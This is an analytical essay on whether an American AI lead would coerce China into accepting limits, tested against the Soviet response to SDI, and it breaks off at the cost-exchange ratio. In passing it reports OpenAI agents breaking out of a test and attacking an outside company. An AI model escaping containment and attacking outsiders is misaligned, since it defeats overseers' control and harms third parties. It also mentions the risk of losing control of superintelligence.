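# Does Outspending a Rival in AI Force Restraint or Provoke Cheaper Responses? The Soviet Reaction to SDI as a Test

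## What is the argument that a large lead in AI would make China accept limits?

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable AI models, and the American companies are ahead. Since 2024, some American researchers, executives and academics have argued that the US government should protect or widen that lead, partly because China would have to agree to limits on AI if it could not catch up. Such limits might cover how fast models improve, who may inspect them, or how armies may use them. The argument resembles an older one about the Cold War. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Its admirers have credited it ever since with pushing Soviet leaders into arms agreements.

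Strategists call this coercion: using a threat or an advantage to make a rival do something it would otherwise not do. A landlord coerces a tenant by threatening to evict him unless he stops drumming at midnight. Coercion seldom works without assurance, a credible promise not to exploit a rival who complies. If the tenant expects to be evicted either way, he has little reason to stop.

A rival that refuses limits can respond in two broad ways. In a symmetric response, it builds the same kind of thing, as when a café owner buys an expensive espresso machine because the café across the road has one. In an asymmetric response, it uses a different and usually cheaper means to defeat or sidestep the programme. The café owner might instead open an hour earlier and sell filter coffee to people on their way to the train.

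### The four links

The argument about China is a chain:

1. The leader spends more than the rival on AI, above all on compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models.
2. The spending becomes a lasting capability gap. The gap is the number of months that pass before the follower's best model matches a level the leader has already reached.
3. The rival sees that it cannot catch up.
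4. The rival therefore accepts limits.

Few people dispute the first link, since American companies outspend Chinese ones by a wide margin. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the fullest defence of the next step, from money to a durable gap. It argues that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, which let each chip do more. Because the best models now do part of the research themselves, the laboratory with the strongest model and the most chips also builds the next model faster. Whether early spending produces a lasting lead or a temporary one depends on whether this loop works.

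Anthropic concedes that Chinese laboratories smuggle in restricted chips, rent them in data centres outside China, and practise distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is an asymmetric response because it gives them near-frontier capability "at a fraction of the cost". Anthropic proposes to close off these routes.

The third link in the argument is that China's government must believe the lead is real and lasting. A government that is far behind may think the gap is temporary or suspect the leader of bluffing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic offers one piece of evidence that Chinese observers noticed, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's comment that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic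 Gatling gun". The analyst was clearly alarmed, but one analyst doesn't speak for the Politburo, and alarm could lead a government to redouble its efforts as easily as to give up.

The last step in the argument looks to me the weakest on its face, because knowing that you cannot win does not by itself make limits attractive. A rival that cannot win can carry on in second place, look for a cheap way around the lead, or try to sabotage the leader's programme. It will choose limits only if the leader adds an effective threat or a reliable assurance.

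The argument also needs every link to hold. Someone who gives each of the last three a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain about a 34% chance. They are probably not independent, since a wider gap should make it easier for the rival to see that it has lost and may make it harder for the rival to trust any later deal.

A lead also gives the leader time, which requires no Chinese agreement. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a safety problem and still be ahead. This use of a lead needs only the first two links. Writers on AI often move between time and leverage without separating them, but a reader can consistently believe that a lead buys time for safety work and that it would not make China any more willing to accept limits.

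### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI hedge fund, made the boldest version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more able than the best human experts, would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and stay ahead. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes that result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI would do decades of weapons research in that time.

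He concludes from this that an early treaty would fail. If a few months' lead decides everything, each side can gain hugely by secretly breaking the treaty, and knows that the other can too. He calls the hope of a safety treaty during a tight race "fanciful". He wants the United States to build a healthy lead first, say two years. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he writes, "that's when we offer a deal to China and other adversaries". Chinese leaders will then understand, he argues, that "their only option is to come to the table".

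Aschenbrenner's version is the most explicit about what China would get. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. His model is the nuclear order, in which Washington offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed to forgo the bomb. He calls that "the only path that's been shown to work".

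The argument has two problems, and I think the first is serious. Aschenbrenner says in the same chapter that a superintelligent military could find and destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they could be used. China would then be relying on an American promise it had no way to enforce. A bigger lead would strengthen American coercion but weaken the assurance that the United States would keep its side, and a deal needs both. The second problem is the precedent. The non-proliferation regime kept the bomb from countries that had none but left the Soviet Union and China with theirs, so it doesn't show much about how to restrain the main rival.

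Aschenbrenner is also less sure than his reputation suggests that spending will secure the lead. He thinks China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", because it adds power stations far faster and American laboratories guard their secrets badly. The second link in his argument therefore depends on laboratory security at least as much as on spending.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, took up the essay's argument within months, according to *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) (roughly, "'We can't let China catch up': America's AI giants grow ever more hawkish"), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that relays reporting by the *Guardian*. The commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

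### Anthropic: protect the lead and use it as leverage

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is milder and more practical. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has stopped most distillation and tightened its export controls, the limits that it and its allies place on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't get the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces.

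Anthropic expects a larger lead to give the United States "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance and trade. It adds that safety talks have the best prospects "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". This is a softer version of the fourth link in the argument, since Anthropic proposes incentives where Aschenbrenner proposes surrender terms.

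Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". Although the company does not say so, this means China never reaches a point where it must concede, because a government that is 18 months behind can stay 18 months behind for as long as it likes. American leverage would have to come from something China wants and the United States can withhold.

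Anthropic offers China little assurance. It wishes for peaceful relations and supports dialogue between AI experts, but in the scenario it hopes for, Chinese AI firms compete for customers only among "a narrow group of autocracies", and the American lead is still growing. A Chinese official reading that scenario would learn what China stands to lose by falling behind, but almost nothing about what it would gain by cooperating.

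### Amodei: slow down, but only by as much as the lead allows

By September 2026 the debate over AI had shifted from winning to slowing down. AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test that summer and attacked an outside company, and AI was speeding up its own development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by calling for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei holds that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

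Amodei writes that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", in a passage quoted by the journalist Alex Shultz in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). A six-month lead would therefore allow a slowdown of at most six months. His reason, quoted by the blogger and debate teacher Stefan Bauschard in *The Race to What?* (2026), is that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". Amodei thinks Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

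So he wants a bigger lead to allow a longer slowdown. He would stop sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them, crack down on unauthorised distillation, and tighten security at the companies. According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he expects these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". This is the breathing-room argument, and as such it is coherent.

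Amodei's argument runs into trouble at its third step, which also requires China's agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he summarizes that step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that this is contradictory, because Amodei asks for China's cooperation and, in the same essay, for measures meant to slow China down. The Global Times is a state outlet with an obvious interest in the matter, but Xiang's objection still holds. Coercion works by making the rival's treatment depend on its conduct. If Washington will tighten chip controls whatever Beijing does, the controls may still slow China, but they cannot serve as a threat, because compliance would not avert them. They also cannot serve as a bargaining chip, an advantage that a government builds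 or keeps in order to trade it away, if nobody is prepared to trade them.

In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". I doubt that such language matters much to Beijing compared with chips. Still, an essay by a company executive is one of the few places where Chinese readers can look for signs of what the United States would do with a commanding lead.

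Amodei himself seems to expect little from the third step. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In December he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. The two statements are consistent if he thinks such a freeze is unlikely.

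### Goldstein and Salib: a threat to trade away

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start with the weakest point in the other arguments. They say China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it "permanently in second place" (Goldstein and Salib 2026). If they are right, the fourth link fails in its usual form. A rival that sees it cannot catch up would refuse limits that freeze it where it stands, and a larger lead would make that position worse.

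The proposal is to keep up the pressure but change the terms. The United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal". The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, describes an exchange in which the United States gives up throttling and both countries pace their AI development. The summary of the proposal doesn't specify what would be throttled. Advanced chips are the natural candidate, because they are what China most needs and what the United States and its allies come closest to controlling, but this is an inference. The choice matters because the threat would be weak if China could smuggle the throttled goods, rent them abroad or soon make them at home.

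This version fixes the flaw in Amodei's, at least in theory. China can avert the threat by agreeing to limits, and because the limits bind both sides, agreeing would not commit China to permanent second place. China would also have to believe that the United States will ease off once China complies, a commitment the hawks would hate to make.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would reverse the order. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then "try very hard" to negotiate a joint slowdown. Only if talks fail, and China seems determined to race regardless, should the United States resume, as slowly as it can without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe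 will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". On that view, the lead alone cannot provide enough time, so an agreement with China is necessary rather than an optional third step. The risk in his plan is that China keeps racing during the pause and the American lead shrinks while the two sides negotiate.

### The trap

The best-known objection to racing for a lead is *The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. It accepts the racers' premises that superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage and that both governments know it, but concludes that these premises make a race likely to end in conflict. An American victory would be about as bad for Beijing as losing a war, so Beijing would have reason to act before it happened. The paper also argues that a race would increase the risk of losing control over the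 AI systems and of damaging liberal democracy at home by concentrating so much power.

Their deeper point is about what kind of game the two countries are in. Advocates of racing tend to picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only for fear that the other will. Simple scores, chosen here for illustration, show the difference (4 is the best outcome for a country, 1 the worst):

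| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the rival restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2. Racing is worth one point more at every value of *p*, so only enforcement, not trust, can make restraint the better choice. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1 and racing *p* + 2, so restraint is better once *p* passes one half. The exact threshold depends on the scores, but its existence matters because inspections and assurances can raise *p*, while a rival's open drive for a decisive lead lowers it.

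Which game-theoretic model applies depends on how bad it would be to win. Someone who expects the winner to keep control of its superintelligence and use it decently will prefer winning to mutual restraint, but someone who thinks a hurried winner may lose control of it will not. The disagreement about China therefore depends largely on how safe people think AI is.

Bauschard makes the military part of the objection, writing that an overwhelming lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could.

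Aschenbrenner anticipates this problem. He offers the deal partly to head off "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western programme, and he expects the incentive for first strikes to be "tremendous". But the offer is supposed to arrive when China knows that it has lost, which is also when a desperate move is most tempting. His better reply is that the alternative, trust, needs verification, and if a secret programme of a few months can decide everything, inspectors have to be very good before *p* gets near one half. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspection than he is. In Anthropic's picture, the contest has no finish line, so neither side would face a last chance to act. That would somewhat reduce both the temptation to make a desperate move and the pressure to concede.

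### Why SDI is the case to test

Admirers of SDI have told its story in the same four steps. The United States spent heavily on a technology in which Soviet industry was weak. The Soviet economy could not sustain a matching effort, so the gap would last. Soviet leaders saw this, and Mikhail Gorbachev therefore came to terms on nuclear arms. The two arguments are similar enough that this account, if correct, gives the case for an American lead over China a real precedent. If it is wrong, it is worth knowing which step failed.

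Aschenbrenner himself explains the arms control of the 1980s differently. In a footnote, he says it worked because it aimed at a stable balance in which each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a commanding advantage by cheating and rushing to build more. That explains why the agreements held, but not why Moscow signed them. On that question, we have minutes and memoranda from the Soviet leadership and diaries by people who attended the meetings. Outsiders have no comparable records for Beijing.

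## What was SDI, and what did the Soviet Union build in response?

President Reagan announced SDI in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. Until then, each superpower had relied on the threat of retaliation to keep the other from attacking. Reagan wanted to shoot down incoming missiles instead, and make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". *From the Archive* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2023) reprints the speech in full. Reagan offered no design or budget. His administration formally established the programme in January 1984 and created an office to run it that March.

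### Layers, money and a treaty

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. In the first few minutes, the boost phase, its burning engines make it easy to see. It then releases its warheads, along with any decoys, and they coast through space for most of the journey before falling back into the atmosphere. SDI's planners wanted weapons for every stage, because each layer of defense would leave fewer warheads for the next to stop. If each of three layers stopped 80% of the warheads that reached it, then out of 10,000 warheads, 2,000 would get past the first layer, 400 past the second and 80 past the third.

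The first layer was the most valuable, since destroying a missile in its boost phase also destroys all its warheads, but it was the hardest to build. A weapon has to be overhead already to hit a missile over Soviet territory within minutes of launch, so planners looked to satellites armed with lasers, particle beams or small interceptors. The most important part of the shield would therefore be in orbit, where Soviet weapons could reach it.

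SDI never got beyond research. The Department of Defense told Congress in 1985 that the work would lead to "decisions on whether or not to implement a defensive strategy". The administration earmarked $26 billion for the first five years, according to Lambeth and Lewis's RAND study, *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy* (1988). Reagan sought $3.7 billion for the 1986 fiscal year, but a House panel proposed $2.5 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for 'Star Wars' Research* (1985). Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted $20.9 billion in funding through fiscal 1991. The largest share, $6.3 billion, went to sensors, while beam weapons got $4.9 billion and weapons that destroy a target by hitting it got $4.8 billion. When the GAO published *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), the United States had spent more than $30 billion and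 deployed none of the system's layers, and the defence secretary had just announced the "end of the Star Wars era".

This matters for the third link in the argument about leads, the rival's belief that the lead will last. Lambeth and Lewis thought that a Soviet planner who knew how often Americans had started and dropped missile defences could reasonably bet on SDI's "low staying power". That bet would have proved right, but only after a decade.

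SDI also strained the ABM Treaty of 1972, in which the two countries had limited their defences against long-range ballistic missiles to two sites each because they accepted that defences would only drive the other side to build more missiles. They had also promised "not to develop, test, and deploy" such defences in space (Gruntman 2015, *Laser space battle station Polyus*). Washington spent much of the 1980s arguing over whether a "broad" reading of the treaty would let it test new technologies such as lasers in orbit.

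### Why a shield frightened Moscow

Soviet leaders saw a missile shield as a threat because it could help the United States strike first, and their reasoning was sound as far as it went. Suppose a defence can stop 500 warheads. It would hardly matter against an all-out Soviet attack with 8,000. But if the United States struck first and left the Soviet Union with 600, only 100 of those would get through, and an American president might consider that survivable. An imperfect shield is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits to be attacked. American intelligence analysts applied the same logic to Soviet defences in a 1983 estimate.

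Even so, Moscow's alarm is puzzling. Soviet scientists told their leaders early on that SDI would be very expensive and that spinning missiles, faster-burning engines or decoys could probably defeat it, so the leaders could have let the Americans waste their money.

According to the historian Peter Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, Soviet officials also feared SDI as a weapon of attack. They avoided its American name and spoke of "space-strike weapons", a term the Soviet military coined to cover devices in orbit that could hit targets on the ground. A laser strong enough to burn through a rising missile might also set fire to a city or kill people in the open, and it would strike without warning. Warning time mattered a great deal to a government whose planners had never forgotten the German surprise attack of 1941. In June 1985, three months after becoming general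 secretary, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that Washington talked of defence but was really working on "a new strategic offensive weapon" to station in orbit.

The fear had some technical basis. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated in 1985 that a laser system powerful enough for missile defence could burn a city in minutes. In March 1986 physicists from the US National Academy of Sciences briefed the State Department on such weapons. They agreed that the weapons were feasible but judged lasers a poor way to start fires and useless against missile silos. Nuclear missiles were already better at destroying targets on the ground. Reagan gave Gorbachev much the same answer at their summit in Reykjavik that October. This did not reassure the Soviet side, because its planners judged weapons by their capabilities rather than by American intentions.

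Soviet warnings about SDI were certainly propaganda in part, but Soviet leaders seem to have believed some of them. In 1987 the KGB asked Bulgaria's secret police to help with "active measures", its term for covert influence campaigns, against SDI. Lambeth and Lewis suspected that Moscow feared a nuclear war much less than it said and worried more about its standing as a superpower. But Gorbachev also made his warnings in private letters to a man he had no hope of fooling about American plans, and in March 1986 he asked his own advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Soviet engineers were also studying space-strike weapons themselves, which may have made Soviet leaders quicker to suspect the United States of wanting them.

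### The Kataev papers

Most of what is known about the Soviet programmes comes from the files of Vitalii Kataev, who designed missiles in Dnepropetrovsk, in Soviet Ukraine, until 1974 and then spent sixteen years in the Communist Party department that oversaw the defence industry. He also belonged to the working group that prepared Soviet positions for arms talks. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired his papers the following year. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists the contents of the twenty boxes folder by folder, including Politburo extracts, instructions to negotiators, tables of test results and Kataev's own notebooks.

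Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) uses the collection to reconstruct the Soviet response programme by programme, and the account below relies mainly on it. Kataev received the industry's proposals, so the files are detailed on what design bureaus wanted to build and when they promised to test it, but contain less on what generals, the KGB and Politburo members said to one another. Podvig fills gaps with interviews and Russian technical histories. He warns that estimates of Soviet military costs are "very unreliable", so he goes by what reached flight tests or deployment. His positive findings are solid because they rest on dated decisions, but where he reports "no evidence" of something, documents held elsewhere could still prove him wrong.

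### Two quiet years

The Soviet leadership denounced Reagan's speech within days and then did very little about it. Kataev's notes include the agenda of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, for the third quarter of 1983. Podvig could not link anything in its roughly twenty meetings to SDI. In August 1983 Moscow proposed a treaty against weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier policy. Lambeth and Lewis, working only from evidence available in the West, also noticed the delay. They attributed it to the American missiles soon to be deployed in Western Europe, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes and which Moscow was trying hard to keep out.

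The commission asked the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons, and his group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Soviet scientists had learned how hard the problem was from Terra-3, a programme in which they spent much of the 1970s trying to destroy warheads with lasers. They closed it in 1978 when the lasers fell short.

Two decisions late in 1984 look like answers to SDI, though neither clearly was one. On 27 November the government approved Kontakt, a rocket that a MiG-31 fighter would fire at satellites up to 600 kilometres high. The approval came two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon that was unrelated to SDI. This was a purely symmetric response, and the industry argued for it simply on the ground that the Americans had such a weapon. Podvig adds in a 2013 version of his study that work on Kontakt continued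 after Congress halted the American tests in 1985.

The other decision concerned Skif, an orbiting laser that Soviet designers had been working on since 1976. They had built no hardware because they had no laser that could work in space. The ministry in charge ordered a demonstration craft, and the government endorsed the new plan in December 1984. Podvig suspects the real reason was that Energia, a giant new rocket, would soon be ready and needed a payload. He grants that SDI made such projects easier to win support for.

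### July 1985: answering in kind

By the summer of 1985 the defence industry had prepared a full response, which the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved on 15 July as two packages. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based missile defences. SK-1000, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft, covered space weapons. The aim was "to create by 1995 a technical and technological base" in case the country ever needed a defence in several layers. Like SDI, the packages included no commitment to deploy anything.

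On paper this was a symmetric response on the American scale. The origins of the main projects, which Podvig traces one by one, make it look rather different:

| Project | Package | What it was | Origin | Schedule in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | D-20 | Missile defence of Moscow | Approved in 1978 | Ready for tests in 1987 |
| A-235 | D-20 | Its successor, for other key centres | Work began in 1975 | Draft design by 1988 |
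| S-550 | D-20 | Movable defence for important sites | Grew out of a project of the early 1960s | Flight tests in 1990 |
| Sambo | D-20 | Metal rods to stop warheads just above a silo | Unclear | Tests in 1989 |
| Skif | SK-1000 | Orbiting laser against satellites | 1976 | Mock-up to fly in 1986 |
| Naryad-V | SK-1000 | Interceptors on old missiles, against satellites | New | Flight tests in 1987 |
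| Kamin | SK-1000 | Space mines | New | Flight tests from 1992 |

Most of the expensive projects in SK-1000 began years before SDI. The program also included nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite then under way, including the Mir space station and Buran, the Soviet space shuttle. Podvig thinks the ministry grouped them together because an anti-SDI label made funds easier to get.

Nikolai Mikhailov, who took over the leading missile defence organisation in 1987 and later became a deputy defence minister, was more critical. Gruntman quotes him as saying that the two ministries' programmes "just repeated in most areas main features of the American programs". Mikhailov calls the competition senseless and thinks it helped to bring the country down. He and Podvig agree that the packages copied SDI but disagree about how much the copying cost. Mikhailov relies on his memory as an insider and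 gives no figures.

Worry in Moscow that the whole system of arms treaties was collapsing also helped the proposal win approval. The United States was openly debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement that capped long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet leaders who disliked missile defences in principle had no alternative plan.

None of this was public. In December 1985, five months after the decision, Velikhov told reporters in Moscow, "We are not getting involved in any adventures" of the Star Wars kind. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’* (1985) reported his denial, along with a list of possible countermeasures that two Soviet military writers had published that week: space mines, coatings to deflect lasers, and more missiles with better aim. Although the denial was false, the list was a fair guide to Soviet thinking. Beijing's public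 statements may likewise mix false denials with useful evidence of its plans.

### The flight of Skif-DM

One Soviet space weapon project got as far as a launch pad. Dwayne Day and Robert G. Kennedy III describe it in Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*. They and Podvig both rely on research by Konstantin Lantratov, a former press officer in the Russian space industry, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than it seems.

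The designers first hoped to shoot down American missiles from orbit. The defence ministry decided that Soviet technology was not advanced enough and told them to target American anti-missile satellites instead, which did not yet exist. The laser they had planned could not do even that, and in 1984 they settled for a one-megawatt gas laser that had already flown on a transport aircraft. Day and Kennedy believe that it could have destroyed a satellite in low orbit. Podvig says that this type of laser was unsuited to that job and would have served for demonstration.

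The decisions of July 1985 sped up the work. Energia was due to make its first flight in 1986, but its intended cargo, the Buran shuttle, would not be ready. The industry received orders to fill the gap with Skif-DM, a mock-up of the laser craft. More than seventy firms worked on the project at some point. The mock-up was 37 metres long, weighed about 80 tonnes and had to be mounted on the rocket's side. It carried no weapon, but it had a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, balloon targets for practice, and vents to release gas as a real laser would. The engineers planned to vent xenon and krypton instead of carbon dioxide so that American analysts would take it for a scientific experiment.

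Work on the launch pad delayed the flight until 1987. By then Gorbachev could hardly hold an anti-missile test in space, because at Reykjavik in October 1986 he had demanded that the United States keep its own tests out of space. Early in 1987 (January according to Day and Kennedy, February according to Podvig), the authorities cancelled the gas release and the target practice. The order to launch the stripped-down craft came only at the last moment. Gorbachev visited the launch site in May but left before the flight. One of his colleagues explained to the rocket's chief designer that a failure would look bad for him and a success would look worse, since the world would accuse him of stepping up the arms race.

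Energia lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked perfectly. Skif-DM, mounted with its engines pointing forward, separated and began to turn round but did not stop turning. When the engines fired, they drove it down instead of up, and it fell into the Pacific. Podvig and the *Smithsonian* article blame a software error, while Westwick blames a faulty guidance sensor. In a release reproduced in *The Polyus's flight*, the Soviet news agency admitted to a failure of "on-board systems" and described Energia as a launcher for scientific work.

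Day and Kennedy argue that in late 1986 the Soviet Union was closer to putting a weapon in space than the United States was. They are right about the hardware on the launch pad, but the flight with a working laser was not due until 1988, and by September 1987 all work on the next craft had stopped. Nobody formally cancelled it. Soviet ministries rarely cancelled projects, and instead let them lose patrons and funds until the engineers left. Podvig finds no sign that work on the other beam weapons in SK-1000 continued after 1987.

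D-20 fared a little better because its core, the A-135 missile defense system for Moscow, was legal under the ABM Treaty, so Gorbachev could support it without embarrassment. He visited its new radar in February 1987. But the military set performance requirements that the engineers could not meet. The system also lost much of its purpose, because it was designed to stop up to 35 Pershing II missiles, the American weapons in Europe that Moscow feared most, and the two governments were about to eliminate those missiles by treaty. The interceptors were installed around Moscow between 1990 and 1992.

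### Countermeasures instead

The change of course began before Skif-DM flew. On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo told the military and the defence industry to work out what Soviet missile forces should look like if both countries made deep cuts, and to "accelerate the work on countermeasures" against a multi-layered American defence, especially the part in space. The defence ministry's proposals are attached to a Politburo extract of 19 May 1987, coincidentally four days after the crash. The Defence Council considered the plans in July, and the party and government approved them soon afterwards.

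There were again two programmes under two ministries. Protivodeystviye, which means "counteraction", aimed to get missiles through a defence. Its measures are easiest to understand alongside the stages of a missile's flight.

To protect missiles during the boost phase, the designers proposed engines that would burn out sooner, leaving orbiting weapons less time to fire. They also proposed spinning the missile so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, and wrapping it in heat-absorbing material. They studied a "modular" version of the heavy R-36M2, which NATO called the SS-18, with eight separate second stages, so that a defender would face eight targets instead of one soon after launch. They calculated that this change would reduce the missile's carrying capacity only slightly.

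Soviet countermeasures included better decoys and manoeuvring warheads for the long coast through space. They also included a glider, a warhead that would skim through the atmosphere for most of its journey to avoid sensors designed to detect warheads arriving from space.

A third group of measures protected the missiles on the ground, since a leaky shield became dangerous when combined with a first strike. Some missiles would move among many shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. Others would sit in silos half a kilometre to a kilometre apart, instead of the usual six to ten, because the first warheads to explode over such a cluster would tend to wreck those coming in behind. Mozyr, a short-range defence that succeeded Sambo, would protect the silos in the last moments before impact.

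Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") was directed at the satellites. It brought together the Radio Industry ministry's projects: Kontakt; IS-MU, an improved ground-launched anti-satellite weapon; and Amulet, a non-nuclear interceptor that would let the Moscow defences hit satellites in low orbit. It also included better early-warning satellites and tracking networks. Unlike missile measures such as decoys, anti-satellite weapons could protect a general staff's headquarters from a laser, because destroying the satellite would stop the laser whatever its target. Officials who shared the fear that Westwick describes therefore had their own reason to protect the anti-satellite work.

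The Soviet Union worked on both copying SDI and countering it throughout, rather than trying the first and then switching to the second. Kontakt and IS-MU were in development by 1984, and research on getting missiles past defences was already part of SP-2000, a modernisation plan that preceded Protivodeystviye. The "symmetric" package of 1985 also included Naryad-V and Kamin, which were meant to knock out American satellites. Between 1985 and 1987 the leadership shifted its support towards countermeasures because they mostly used technology that Soviet factories already had.

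Countermeasures such as missile decoys also suited a government that wanted to negotiate. It could plan them without deploying them, whereas an orbiting laser would undercut Gorbachev's diplomacy as soon as anyone noticed it.

### What came of it

Most of the plans were never carried out, including every Protivodeystviye scheme for Soviet missiles. A memorandum of January 1987 explains why. It sets out four situations that planners might face. In the first, both countries kept to SALT II and the ABM Treaty. In the second, the United States left the ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union then dropped SALT II. In the third, both sides halved their forces and kept the ABM Treaty. In the fourth, the United States left every treaty after the cuts. The heavy countermeasures were meant for the bad cases, which did not occur while the Soviet Union existed. Timing also mattered, because a new generation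 of missiles had begun to enter production around 1983, and the next, which could have had the new features built in, was not due until the mid-1990s.

Lambeth and Lewis wrote in January 1988 that they saw little sign of a Soviet crash effort against SDI. Podvig's documents support this, showing that even the approved programmes had leisurely schedules, with reports due at the end of the decade and no dates for many of the tests.

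Three projects reached flight tests by 1990. The first was IS-MU, an improved anti-satellite weapon. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to stop it, hoping to strengthen the Soviet position in the arms talks. The industry resisted, arguing in part that the weapon would be a useful bargaining chip. IS-MU was in service from April 1991 to August 1993. Naryad-V, which at one point might have put a hundred interceptors in ordinary missile silos, made one short test flight in November 1990. Its upper stage was later used to launch satellites.

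Of the Soviet responses to SDI, Albatros has lasted the longest. It began in February 1987 as a new intercontinental missile with a gliding warhead. The government cancelled the missile in September 1989, but the design bureau kept the glider and flew it twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as an answer to the missile defences that President George W. Bush was planning. It was still in development when Podvig wrote in 2017.

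The missile half of Albatros also had a successor, a simpler, single-warhead missile called Universal that the government ordered in 1989. One bureau designed a version for silos and another a version for trucks. The silo version's designers were in Ukraine, so when the Soviet Union broke up, the Moscow bureau designing the truck version took over both and finished the missile as the Topol-M. Russia would have needed a new missile in the 1990s whatever Reagan had done, so SDI was only part of the reason for the Topol-M. The first two went into silos in 1997. The first truck-borne regiment entered service in 2006, thirteen years after Washington declared the Star Wars era over.

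## Was it cheaper to defeat SDI than to build it?

The Soviet shift from copying SDI to countering it saved money only if a countermeasure cost less than the part of the shield that it cancelled. Defence analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = what the rival must spend to cancel an addition to a programme ÷ what the addition cost

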